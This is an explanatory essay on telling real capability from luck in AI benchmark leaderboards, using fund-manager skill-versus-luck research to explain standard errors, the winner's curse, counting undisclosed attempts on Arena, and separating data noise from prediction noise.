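# Telling capability from luck when choosing AI models from leaderboards

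## Scores, chance and the comparison with fund managers

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for marking each one, used to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. Companies use leaderboards to decide which model to buy, and developers advertise when their models rank first. But a score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark and partly on how the model happens to answer them in a particular run, so the top model is usually both capable and lucky.

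Financial economists were trying to tell skill from luck among mutual fund managers before language models existed. Thousands of managers publish their returns, and some would beat the market even if none of them had any skill. The economists' methods, many of them borrowed from general statistics, also apply to leaderboards with some changes.

### From task results to a ranking

To build a leaderboard, the operator has each model attempt every task and gives it a mark for each attempt, which is 1 or 0 on a pass/fail benchmark. The operator then averages each model's marks and ranks the models from highest average to lowest. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, works this way. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, counted 173 entries on it in a snapshot from February 2026. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points.

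To estimate how much of such a rise could be chance, we need to know what population of tasks the benchmark samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger population of similar tasks that nobody ever sees in full. A model's **true score** is the average it would get over that whole population, and its **observed score** is its average on the tasks actually run. For example, if a model would pass 70% of all such tasks but passes 360 of the 500 in the benchmark, its true score is 70 and its observed score is 72.

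The **standard error** is the typical size of the chance error in an observed score. For pass/fail tasks Miller gives it as

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the observed score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. A model that passes 350 tasks out of 500 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. The observed score falls within one standard error of the true score about two times in three, and within two standard errors about 19 times in 20. Near the top of SWE-bench Verified, where the leaders scored 79.2%, the same formula gives about 1.8 points, more than double the median rise of 0.8. That does not make every such rise an accident, since two models that attempt the same tasks share the luck of the draw to some extent, and a task-by-task comparison is more precise than either score alone. It does mean that the ranking by itself settles very little.

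Suppose a buyer runs 20 models on the same 500 pass/fail tasks and labels them A to T in order of their observed scores.

| Model | Tasks passed | Observed score (%) | Model | Tasks passed | Observed score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 373 | 74.6 | K | 349 | 69.8 |
| B | 370 | 74.0 | L | 348 | 69.6 |
| C | 362 | 72.4 | M | 346 | 69.2 |
| D | 359 | 71.8 | N | 345 | 69.0 |
| E | 357 | 71.4 | O | 343 | 68.6 |
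| F | 355 | 71.0 | P | 342 | 68.4 |
| G | 354 | 70.8 | Q | 341 | 68.2 |
| H | 352 | 70.4 | R | 339 | 67.8 |
| I | 351 | 70.2 | S | 335 | 67.0 |
| J | 350 | 70.0 | T | 329 | 65.8 |

The average of the 20 scores is 70.0. Model A leads model B by 0.6 points, which is three tasks. The buyer wants to know whether A is really the best of the 20, and what score to expect from A on new tasks of the same kind.

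### Why the highest score is too high

Each of the 20 scores is unbiased. If the buyer repeatedly drew 500 fresh tasks, each model's observed scores would average out to its true score. This is no longer true of a score the buyer picks *because* it is the highest.

An example with two models shows why. Suppose both have a true score of 70, and chance either adds 2 points to each model's score or subtracts 2, independently and with equal odds. There are four equally likely results: 72 and 72, 72 and 68, 68 and 72, and 68 and 68. Each model averages 70, but the higher of the two scores is 72 in three cases and 68 in one, so it averages 71. The extra point comes entirely from picking the higher score, not from cheating or faulty measurement. With ten such models, the top score would be 72 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so it would average almost 2 points above the true score.

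This is the **winner's curse**, the tendency of the best observed score among many to overstate the winner's true score. In the example with two models, the winner shows 71 on average and is worth 70. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Xu and colleagues define its size as the average, over repeated draws of tasks, of

(observed score of whichever model comes first) − (true score of that same model)

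and point out that sorting distorts the rest of the table as well. Among models of equal ability, those near the bottom have scores that are too low.

An ordinary error bar does not correct for this. The usual 95% interval around model A's score of 74.6 would be right if the buyer had picked A before seeing any results. But the buyer picked A afterwards, from 20 candidates, and the interval does not account for the other 19.

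The curse is worse when scores are noisier, when there are more candidates and when the candidates are closer in true ability. A model that was truly 20 points better than its rivals would come first regardless of chance, and its score would need almost no correction. Xu and colleagues see current leaderboards as close to the worst case, with a great many entries, narrow gaps at the top and weekly claims of new records based on fractions of a point.

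### The terms of a statistical test

Statistical tests measure how surprising the data would be if there were no real difference. Five terms come up often in these tests. In the examples below, a team compares a new model, X, with a fixed, known score of 70 on a benchmark of 500 tasks.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Null hypothesis** | The assumption under test that there is no real difference | "The true score of X is 70." |
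| **p-value** | The chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true | With a true score of 70, X would score 74 or more about 3 times in 100, so an observed 74 has a p-value of about 0.03. |
| **Family-wise error rate** | The chance of making at least one false claim in a set of comparisons | Twenty independent tests at the 5% level, with no real difference anywhere, produce at least one false claim 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). |
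| **False discovery rate** | The expected share of false claims among the claims made | If a fifth of the improvements a team announces are, on average, pure luck, the rate is 20%. |
| **Power** | The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size | If the true score of X is 73, a test at the 5% level detects the improvement only about 40% of the time. |

"At the 5% level" means that the team claims a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it is not the chance that the hypothesis is true, although people often read it that way. A p-value of 0.03 for model X therefore does not mean a 97% chance that X is better than 70. And because the test would detect a real three-point improvement less than half the time, failing to find a difference does not show that two models are equal.

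The two error rates suit different jobs. A buyer signing one contract based on one claim has reason to keep the family-wise rate low. A team screening 300 prompts for a few worth a closer look can accept some false positives, provided it knows roughly what share of its picks they will be.

Such tests are still uncommon in reports on language models. Miller describes a "highest number is best" habit of printing the top result in bold without testing whether its lead is significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these tests, re-analyses one public comparison of many models. In that comparison, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

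### Why fund research got there first

An investor reading a table of fund returns is in much the same position as the buyer with 20 models, but with far more candidates and worse data. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) studied 2,076 American share funds in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, and Harvey and Liu (2022) studied 4,007 in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*.

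A raw return is a poor measure of a manager's skill, because a fund that simply takes more risk will earn more in good years. Researchers therefore use **alpha**, a fund's return beyond what its exposure to known market risks explains. The standard way to estimate it is a regression on monthly returns. In the version that Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, use as their main yardstick, it reads

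R − Rf = a + b(RM − Rf) + s·SMB + h·HML + e

R is the fund's return, Rf the return on short-term government bills and RM the return on the whole stock market. SMB is the extra return of small companies over large ones, and HML is the extra return of cheap "value" shares over expensive "growth" shares. The slopes b, s and h describe a passive portfolio that has the same exposures as the fund but needs no stock-picking. The leftover e is the month's noise, and the intercept a estimates alpha. If a fund returned 9% in a year and the matching passive portfolio returned 8%, the fund's estimated alpha is 1%.

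A fund's true alpha is related to its estimated alpha as a true score is to an observed score. A fund with a true alpha of zero can have a high estimated alpha, and *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust Mutual Fund Selection* (2026) still starts from this point. Suppose, as Barras and colleagues do, that every manager has just enough skill to cover costs. At the 5% level, 5% of the funds will still have a statistically significant alpha, and half of those alphas will be positive. Among 2,076 funds, about 52 will therefore appear to outperform even though their true alpha is zero.

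Fund returns are also extremely noisy. Cornell's *Skill Versus Luck And Investment Performance* models performance as the sum of skill, which lasts, and luck, which does not. It shows that the weight an investor should give to a good year depends on how much of the variation between managers comes from each. Cornell applied this model to 1,034 funds that invest in large, cheaply priced companies. Random noise made up 92% of the variation in their performance, according to CBS News' *Are Outperforming Active Managers Lucky or Skillful?* At that level of noise, a fund that beat its peers by 10 percentage points in a year has an expected skill advantage of 0.8 points.

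Longer records help separate skill from luck, but slowly. Experts still disagree about whether any fund managers beat the market through skill. Two well-known studies resampled similar fund data thousands of times and reached opposite conclusions.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The two fields share the features that produce the winner's curse: there are many candidates, people choose the one with the best past result, and winners get publicity, which brings funds more money. Barras and colleagues estimate that 18% of the funds with the largest inflows were truly skilled over the five years up to the inflow, but only 2.4% were over the five years after it. A partial explanation is that a manager with a good idea and a lot of new money soon runs out of places to use the idea. The comparison starts to fail here, because a language model does not get worse at a task when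 more customers sign up to use the model.

A larger difference is that models can repeat the test. Nobody can rerun the 1990s to see whether a fund manager would have done as well with different luck, and another year of evidence takes a year to arrive. A model can answer the same 500 tasks ten times, which averages out the variation in its answers. Reruns don't reduce the luck in which 500 tasks the benchmark contains, but the buyer can reduce it by writing or buying more tasks. Fund selection is close to hopeless in large part because data is scarce, a problem that model buyers can mostly solve by spending money.

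Funds also trade against one another. Fama and French stress that active investing is a zero-sum game before costs. If passive investors earn the market's return, whatever some active investors gain over the market, others lose. After costs the sum is negative. Fund researchers therefore have a natural null hypothesis, an alpha of zero, because that is what the average active dollar must earn before costs. Models have no equivalent, because a model that passes a task takes nothing away from the others, and the buyer's 20 candidates could all be better than last year's best. Whoever tests a model must therefore decide whether "no difference" means equality with the model now in use, the runner-up or the group average, depending on the question the test is meant to answer.

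True ability also varies far more between models than between funds. Fama and French estimate that true alpha, before fund expenses, varies between funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, so fewer than one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25% a year. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the best scores rose by 30 percentage points within a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Luck over several hundred tasks could not plausibly produce a gap that large. It would therefore be a serious mistake to conclude from fund research that model rankings as a whole are mostly noise.

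Among the top models, the comparison with fund managers holds again. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the leading models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model with a 22-point lead would win about 53 of every 100 votes. On some benchmarks of professional work in tax, finance and law, as little as 3 percentage points separated the best 15 models. Serious buyers have normally ruled out the weak candidates already, so they are choosing among models that are about as hard to tell apart as funds are. The 20 invented models, with less than 9 points between first and last, are a shortlist of this kind.

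### Errors that are not luck

Chance is only one reason why a score can mislead. Training a model on the test questions, which researchers call contamination, raises its score without a matching rise in ability. Faulty questions also distort scores, as does tuning a model to the tastes of one platform's voters. According to Stanford HAI, outsiders alleged in 2025 that Meta had used specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings and might have trained on benchmark data, but Meta disputed this.

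These distortions behave differently from luck. Before anyone picks a winner, chance errors are as likely to lower a model's score as to raise it, and they shrink as tasks are added, with four times as many tasks halving the standard error. Contamination pushes scores up, and adding tasks from the same leaked source makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. A significance test cannot detect contamination, since a model that has memorised the questions will pass the test easily. A private benchmark, whose questions developers never see, guards against contamination, but Xu and colleagues note that the winner's curse remains because it comes from sampling noise. They also list two biases that their correction for luck does not remove, which are selective reporting and adaptive submissions, where developers adjust their entries in response to earlier scores.

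Selective reporting doesn't fit neatly into either kind of error. When a developer tries 30 versions of a model and publishes the best score, only luck and selection are at work, but a reader who sees one entry has no way to allow for the other 29. For the invented shortlist, we assume that the tasks are sound, that no model trained on them, and that there are no scores beyond the 20 shown. Any difference between model A's 74.6 and its true score is then due to chance.

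## Counting every model, seed and prompt that was tried

A developer usually has several scores to choose from and publishes one of them. The winner's curse grows with the number of candidates, so counting them has to come before any statistical test.

### What counts as an attempt

An attempt is any result that the developer saw and would have published if it had been the best. Many attempts involve no new model.

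| Kind of attempt | What changes | How selection enters |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The model itself, or the version of it | The developer lists the best of 12 fine-tuned versions. |
| Training seeds | The random numbers that set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data | The developer trains five times and releases the best result. |
| Checkpoints | How far training had gone when the developer saved a copy | The developer scores every saved copy and keeps the highest. |
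| Prompts | The wording of the instructions | The developer tries several wordings and reports one. |
| Agent frameworks | The software, or "harness", that gives the model tools and manages its steps | The developer reports the harness that suits the model best. |
| Repeated runs | Nothing except chance in the model's answers | The developer reports the best run. |
| Benchmarks | The test set | The developer leaves out the tests where the model did badly. |

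These choices multiply, so testing three checkpoints with five prompts each and four runs per prompt produces 60 scores. A developer who publishes the highest has made 60 attempts, even if the announcement describes one model.

Averaging five runs counts as one attempt with less prediction noise (the variation that comes from a model answering the same task differently each time), but reporting the best of the five counts as five attempts. If an announcement mentions "five runs" without specifying whether the score is the average or the best, readers can't tell how many attempts to count.

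Leaving out benchmarks can make a model appear better than its rival without inflating any score. If two equally good models are tested on ten benchmarks, each will come out ahead on about five, and a developer who reports only the favourable five will appear to have won on every benchmark. *questionable practices ml* catalogues 44 practices that can undermine reported results, with a focus on language models and public benchmarks.

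### Why near-copies count for less

Some attempts are nearly identical. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for July 2026 lists the addition of Claude Opus 5 to several rankings at two effort levels, and of GPT-5.6 Sol to the coding ranking with and without a particular harness. Counting each of these as a full attempt would overstate how much luck could have affected the results.

Picking the highest score helps only because the chance errors in the scores differ. Two near-copies of a model that attempt the same tasks tend to have similar chance errors. At the extreme, a developer who submits the same set of answers 20 times gets 20 equal scores and gains nothing by choosing among them.

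The correlation, ρ, between two attempts' marks on the same tasks, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, measures how much luck they share. It is 1 if both attempts pass exactly the same tasks and about 0 if passing a task on one attempt is unrelated to passing it on the other. When the tasks are a random draw, ρ is also the correlation between the chance errors in the two scores. Shared luck moves all the scores up or down together, so selection can exploit only the rest, which is typically √(1 − ρ) standard errors in size.

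The next table gives the average amount by which the best of several equally good, independent attempts beats the true score.

| Independent attempts | Lead of the best, in standard errors | Independent attempts | Lead of the best, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 20 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 24 | 1.95 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 50 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 200 | 2.75 |

A buyer can estimate the effective number of attempts from ρ, the average correlation over all pairs of attempts. Multiplying the lead for the actual number of attempts by √(1 − ρ) gives a reduced lead, and the effective number is the number of independent attempts that has that lead. If the marks of the buyer's 20 models had an average correlation of 0.5, the lead would fall from 1.87 to 1.32, and the 20 models would count as about seven independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, they would count as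 two.

The method assumes that all pairs are about equally similar, so it gives the wrong count when the attempts fall into families. For example, if four unrelated models are each entered five times with identical answers, the 20 entries amount to four attempts. But because most pairs are unrelated, the average correlation is only 0.21, and the calculation gives 13. Merging the near-identical entries first and applying the formula to what remains is better.

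### Private testing on Arena

The best-documented dispute over undisclosed attempts concerns Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a site where voters compare two models without knowing which models they are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argues that a few companies tested models privately on the site and then chose which scores to make public.

Their data cover about 2 million of these contests, or battles, and 243 models. Arena's released records leave out private tests, so the team also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. The team identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. After Meta's 27 tests, one model appeared on the public leaderboard, in second place.

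LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers the charge of favouritism but does not contest the count. The operators wrote that any provider could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They added that in 2025 they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, a developer whose data and models the study used, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This is a fair answer about access, but it doesn't address selection, because every company's score would be too high if each tested 27 variants and published the best.

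The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and tracked the highest rating as the number of variants grew. They report two inconsistent results. In a summary, they write that 10 variants raise the top rating by about 100 points, but in the main discussion and the appendix explaining the simulation, they write that 20 variants raise it by about 50. The second figure is safer to quote because it appears with the explanation of the simulation.

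LMArena objected that neither number is very relevant to Arena, because the gain depends on how widely the simulated variants differ and the researchers chose that spread arbitrarily. LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The objection about the spread is correct, but the researchers' appendix also calculates the gain for identical variants, which can differ only by luck. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, it gives 17.7 points, using an approximation that runs high. The exact average for 50 independent attempts is 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, which is only a few points above LMArena's result.

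LMArena calls such boosts minimal. Eleven points adds fewer than two wins in every 100 votes, which a user would hardly notice. But 11 points is half of the 22-point gap that separated the leading models of four companies in March 2026.

The researchers also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted the same checkpoint of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena, whose reply gives the lower score as 1054, pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. That is correct, because each interval extends about 21 points either way, and two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart roughly one time in four.

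That reply supports the researchers' argument as much as it answers it, because a company that can submit the same model twice and keep the higher score gains about six points on average from noise of this size. In a second test, the team entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059. Luck would produce a gap that large between equal models only about three times in 100, so Arena's voters probably had a real preference between the two versions.

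In a separate part of the dispute, Singh and colleagues estimate that two providers each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and that training on such data can raise results on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, with no human votes. Any real gain comes from fitting a model to the test, not from luck.

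### Picking a lucky variant or a better one

The two Aya experiments show why a large gain from private testing is not necessarily a large error. When the variants are identical, the whole gain is luck and disappears on new votes. But when they differ, the winner is probably better than the rest and keeps most of its lead. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, argues that the simulation confuses these two cases, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

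The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* makes it possible to separate capability from luck. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is about 6.3 points. Suppose the true ratings of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of the appendix's cases. The observed ratings would then have a variance of about 440, with 400 from real differences and 40 from noise. The highest of the 50 would be about 47 points above the family's average. Because real differences account for 400/440 of the variance, they would account for about 43 of those points, and luck for the other 4.

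The answer depends on what the reader wants to know. A buyer who will use the winning variant needs to subtract 4 points. Someone comparing two companies' research faces a 47-point gap that arose because one company entered 50 variants and the other entered one. Singh and colleagues addressed this second problem when they showed that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if its developer enters more variants.

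The buyer's answer also depends on the company selling the variant it tested. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that the public could download. The customised version may well have earned its rating, but buyers could learn little from that rating about the model they could get.

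### Arena's rules in 2026

LMArena changed its rules after the dispute. Under its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), a new model's score carried a "provisional" label if the provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label stayed until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

Arena has since dropped both numbers. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, labels a score "preliminary" if some of its votes predate the model's release, until there are "enough" new ones. This covers more models than the old rule, but Arena now decides how many new votes are enough. Providers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it finishes the test and releases the score. A provider that wants an early public listing must confirm in writing that the tested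 model is the one it will release. Arena's later, undated *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these rules. Neither policy requires anyone to publish the number of variants tested.

That number can be large. LMArena had evaluated more than 400 public models and run more than 300 pre-release tests by the time it published *Celebrating Community Impact*. Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

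Fresh votes reduce the bias, as the operators say, but how fast depends on whether the old votes still count. The "preliminary" label implies that votes from before the release do, in which case the fresh votes only dilute them. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, another 2,000 votes leave it about 7 points too high, and another 9,000 leave it about 3 points too high. If Arena dropped the earlier votes, the bias would disappear at once, but the score would be noisier until new votes came in. Arena can do this. On 12 July 2026, according to the changelog, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

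### How fund companies did the same thing

Fund companies had a similar practice long before Arena existed. In **fund incubation**, a company privately starts several funds with its own money and runs them for a few years. It then opens the best performers to the public and closes the others. Investors see the excellent records of the surviving funds but never hear about the ones that closed.

*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that incubated funds, which are run privately before opening to the public, beat other funds by 3.5% after adjustment for risk. They attracted more money once they opened, but their lead then disappeared. Almost a quarter of new funds between 1996 and 2005 began this way, according to the Darden School of Business, where Evans teaches. One company incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund,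 but its results as a public fund were mediocre.

Luck probably explains most of the reversal, but conditions also changed. *Star Creation*, a law review article on incubation, reports that some companies subsidised their incubated funds and stopped once the public could buy them. Private funds were also easier to run because they had no customers moving money in and out. Similarly, when a customised model does well in testing but never reaches buyers, its results are genuine but belong to a different product from the one buyers get.

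Evans also tested several ways to remove the bias from the fund data. Filtering by a fund's age, or by the date it received its ticker (the code the public uses to look it up), removed the bias. Leaving out small funds did not, although incubated funds tend to be small. The remedy is to discard the part of the record that the company could see when it made its choice, which for a model on Arena means the votes from before its release.

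Fund returns are much noisier than model scores, so a model picked this way should lose less of its lead than the incubated funds did.

### Scores that disappear from the record

Incubation hides failures before the public sees them, while **survivorship bias** arises when failures drop out of the record later. Fund companies close funds with poor returns or merge them into better ones, so a list of the funds still trading today overstates how well the average fund did, even if every figure on it is accurate.

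Suppose, for example, that the table omits P to T, the five lowest of the 20 shortlisted models. The average rises from 70.0 to 70.9, although no model has improved. A new reader will also think that model A came first out of 15.

A reader counting how many models were tried should include retired models as well as current ones, whatever the reason for their retirement. In spring 2025 Chatbot Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models were appearing in an average of 10 battles or fewer. The operators promised to mark retired models clearly, and have kept a public list since June 2025. Retirement doesn't prove that a model failed, because Arena also retires models when a newer one in the same series arrives. In June 2026, for example, it removed a preview version of Qwen3.7 Plus from its image-understanding leaderboard on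 the day it added the full version.

### What to do when the count is undisclosed

Developers publish most scores without saying how many models, seeds and prompts they tried. The simplest remedy is to ask the developer how many scores it saw and what they averaged. Nobody picked the average for being high, so it is a fair estimate of how good a typical variant is.

If the developer won't answer, public information can give a minimum count. Teams often mention in technical reports how many prompts or seeds they tried, and version numbers may have gaps. Singh and colleagues reached their figure of 27 for Meta by asking anonymous models who had made them. Such a count is almost always too low. They did not look at Arena's coding leaderboard, and Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the image leaderboard.

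A reader can also work backwards from a lead to the number of attempts that would produce it by luck alone. Model X, for example, scored 74 on 500 tasks against a fixed score of 70. The standard error is 2.05 points, so X is 1.95 standard errors ahead. The table of leads shows that the best of 24 independent attempts would do that well on average, even if they all had a true score of 70. If the developer tried only X, with two prompts, luck is a poor explanation. If the developer trained with five seeds and tried five prompts on each, there were 25 attempts, and luck could account for the entire improvement.

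But 25 variants of one model are near-copies. If their scores had an average correlation of 0.5, the best score would be only about 2.8 points too high on average, and it would take more than 200 tries for luck to produce a 4-point lead. The claim for X would then look much stronger, but readers could check this only with the other variants' task-by-task results, which developers seldom publish. Without those results, it is safer to treat the tries as independent and the published score as an upper limit until X has been tested on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

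## Measuring the noise in a score and in a difference between scores

The winner's curse depends on the number of attempts and the size of the chance error in each score. Anyone with a model's task-by-task marks can calculate that error, and anyone with two models' marks can calculate the error in the gap between their scores.

### The error in one score

If a model's true score on a pass/fail benchmark is p, written as a fraction, a randomly drawn task earns a mark of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of a mark is its average squared distance from p:

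p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of that, √(p(1 − p)/n), where the observed score estimates the unknown p. A model that scores 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.05 percentage points, so its 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 66.0% to 74.0%.

If tasks carry partial credit, the variance of the marks replaces p(1 − p). Miller points out that the Llama 3 technical report used the pass/fail formula for fractional marks as well, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

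### Data noise and prediction noise

Those 2.05 points combine two kinds of chance. **Data noise** is the variation that arises because the benchmark contains one set of tasks and not another. The rest is prediction noise, the variation between runs. To separate them, let pᵢ be the share of many attempts at task i that the model would pass. Then

p(1 − p) = (variance of the pᵢ) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

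The variance of the pᵢ is the data noise, and the other term is the prediction noise. The data noise equals the average of pᵢ² minus p², and the prediction noise equals p minus the average of pᵢ². The equation holds because the averages of pᵢ² cancel when the two are added, leaving p − p².

A model that always passes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest has only data noise, while a model with a 70% chance of passing each task has only prediction noise. In a single run on 500 tasks, both have a standard error of 2.05 points. Rerunning the consistent model on the same tasks would produce the same score every time, so a buyer who judged the noise by the spread between reruns would put it at zero. A new set of 500 tasks would typically move that score by about two points.

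Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a similar example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and another gets 52. Even if neither model ever changes an answer, the standard deviation of the number right on a new set of 100 questions is 5, so the two-question lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better. Wang criticizes the published confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, because they include only prediction noise.

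The right noise to count depends on the claim. Prediction noise is enough when only these particular tasks matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public. A buyer who expects the model to meet other tasks of the same kind must include data noise. For an average of K runs per task, the standard error is

√( (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n )

so reruns help until data noise is nearly all that remains. In Miller's worked example, where pass probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

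Miller advises against trying to remove prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In a true/false version of the same example, a temperature of zero turns every pass probability into 0 or 1. The variance of a single run stays the same, but all of it is now data noise, which reruns cannot reduce. Wang found this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total noise was similar. Lowering the temperature can also change what the model is able to do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one coding agent's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, and its scores still varied between runs.

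### The error in a difference

If two models attempt separate sets of tasks, the variances of their scores add up. Two models near 70% on 500 tasks each would have a standard error of √(2.05² + 2.05²), or 2.90 points, on the gap between them. A **paired comparison** subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each shared task, and the variance becomes

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

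The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. For two models with equal variances and a correlation of ρ between their marks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2(1 − ρ)) times that of one score. If ρ is 0.5 for any two of the 20 shortlisted models, the multiplier is 1, so the standard error of the difference is also 2.05 points.

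The same figure can also be calculated from the luck that the models do not share. That part of each model's error is 2.05 × √0.5 = 1.45 points. The gap between two models contains two such parts, which combine to 1.45 × √2 = 2.05 points.

Model A's lead over model B is 0.6 points, less than a third of a standard error. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from −3.4 to 4.6, and two equally good models would score at least 0.6 points apart about three times in four. Even in a single comparison planned in advance, A's lead would have to be about 4 points to be significant at the 5% level, and correcting for many comparisons would increase the required lead.

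Counting disagreements gives almost the same answer with less arithmetic. Tasks that both models pass or both fail don't affect the gap between their scores. The standard error of the gap, in tasks, is roughly the square root of the number of tasks on which the models disagree. Two typical models on the shortlist would disagree on about 105 of the 500 tasks. If A alone passed 54 and B alone passed 51, A would lead by 3 tasks, with a standard error of √105, or about 10 tasks. Wang shows that this calculation agrees closely with the bootstrap, which redraws the tasks many times with replacement, and with the sign test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss.

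### How much pairing and averaging help in practice

Most leaderboards don't publish correlations between models, so Wang measured the paired error directly. The study used millions of scores on individual questions to compare every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all.

On most benchmarks, the paired error of a difference came out close to the ordinary error of one score:

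SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

A reader can therefore estimate the noise in a gap from one score and the number of tasks. For equally good models, the rule amounts to a correlation of 0.5 between their marks. Wang explains it by assuming that two similar models have the same chance of passing any given task, and that most tasks are nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Specifically, Wang assumes that the pass probabilities follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which makes the paired variance p(1 − p), the same as the variance of a single model's marks.

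Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. The same tasks are hard for similar models, so pairing removes much of the data noise, but each model's run-to-run variation is independent of the other's and doesn't cancel. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the data part of the paired standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. For two training runs from the same starting point, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the data part was about a sixth of the prediction part.

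Pairing and averaging therefore work best together. Wang's example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
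| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

For the shortlist, suppose the data part of the paired error is half the prediction part. The 2.05-point error then combines 0.92 points from data noise and 1.83 from prediction noise. Running both models five times would reduce the combined error to 1.23 points. Unlimited reruns would still leave 0.92, so rerunning on these 500 tasks could not make a 0.6-point lead significant.

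The pattern has exceptions. At low temperatures data noise can dominate, and on multiple-choice tests the paired error is larger than the rule predicts when models do little better than guessing. All of Wang's benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong, so the rule may not carry over to essays or conversations. Averaging measures how good a typical answer is, but the user may not receive a typical answer. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance, both would approach 100% accuracy when the user takes a majority vote over many answers.

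### Related tasks and small benchmarks

The formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may fail them all. If the groups each have m tasks and marks within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. If the buyer's 500 tasks came in 100 groups of five with r = 0.3, the standard error would rise from 2.05 to about 3.0 points.

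Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models, using clustered standard errors, which add the covariances between scores in the same group to the variance. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed.

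Repeated answers to one task also form a group. Suppose a buyer runs a model ten times on the 500 tasks and treats the results as 5,000 independent marks. At a score of 70%, the formula would give an error of 0.65 points. If data and prediction noise are equal in size, the correct error is 1.52 points.

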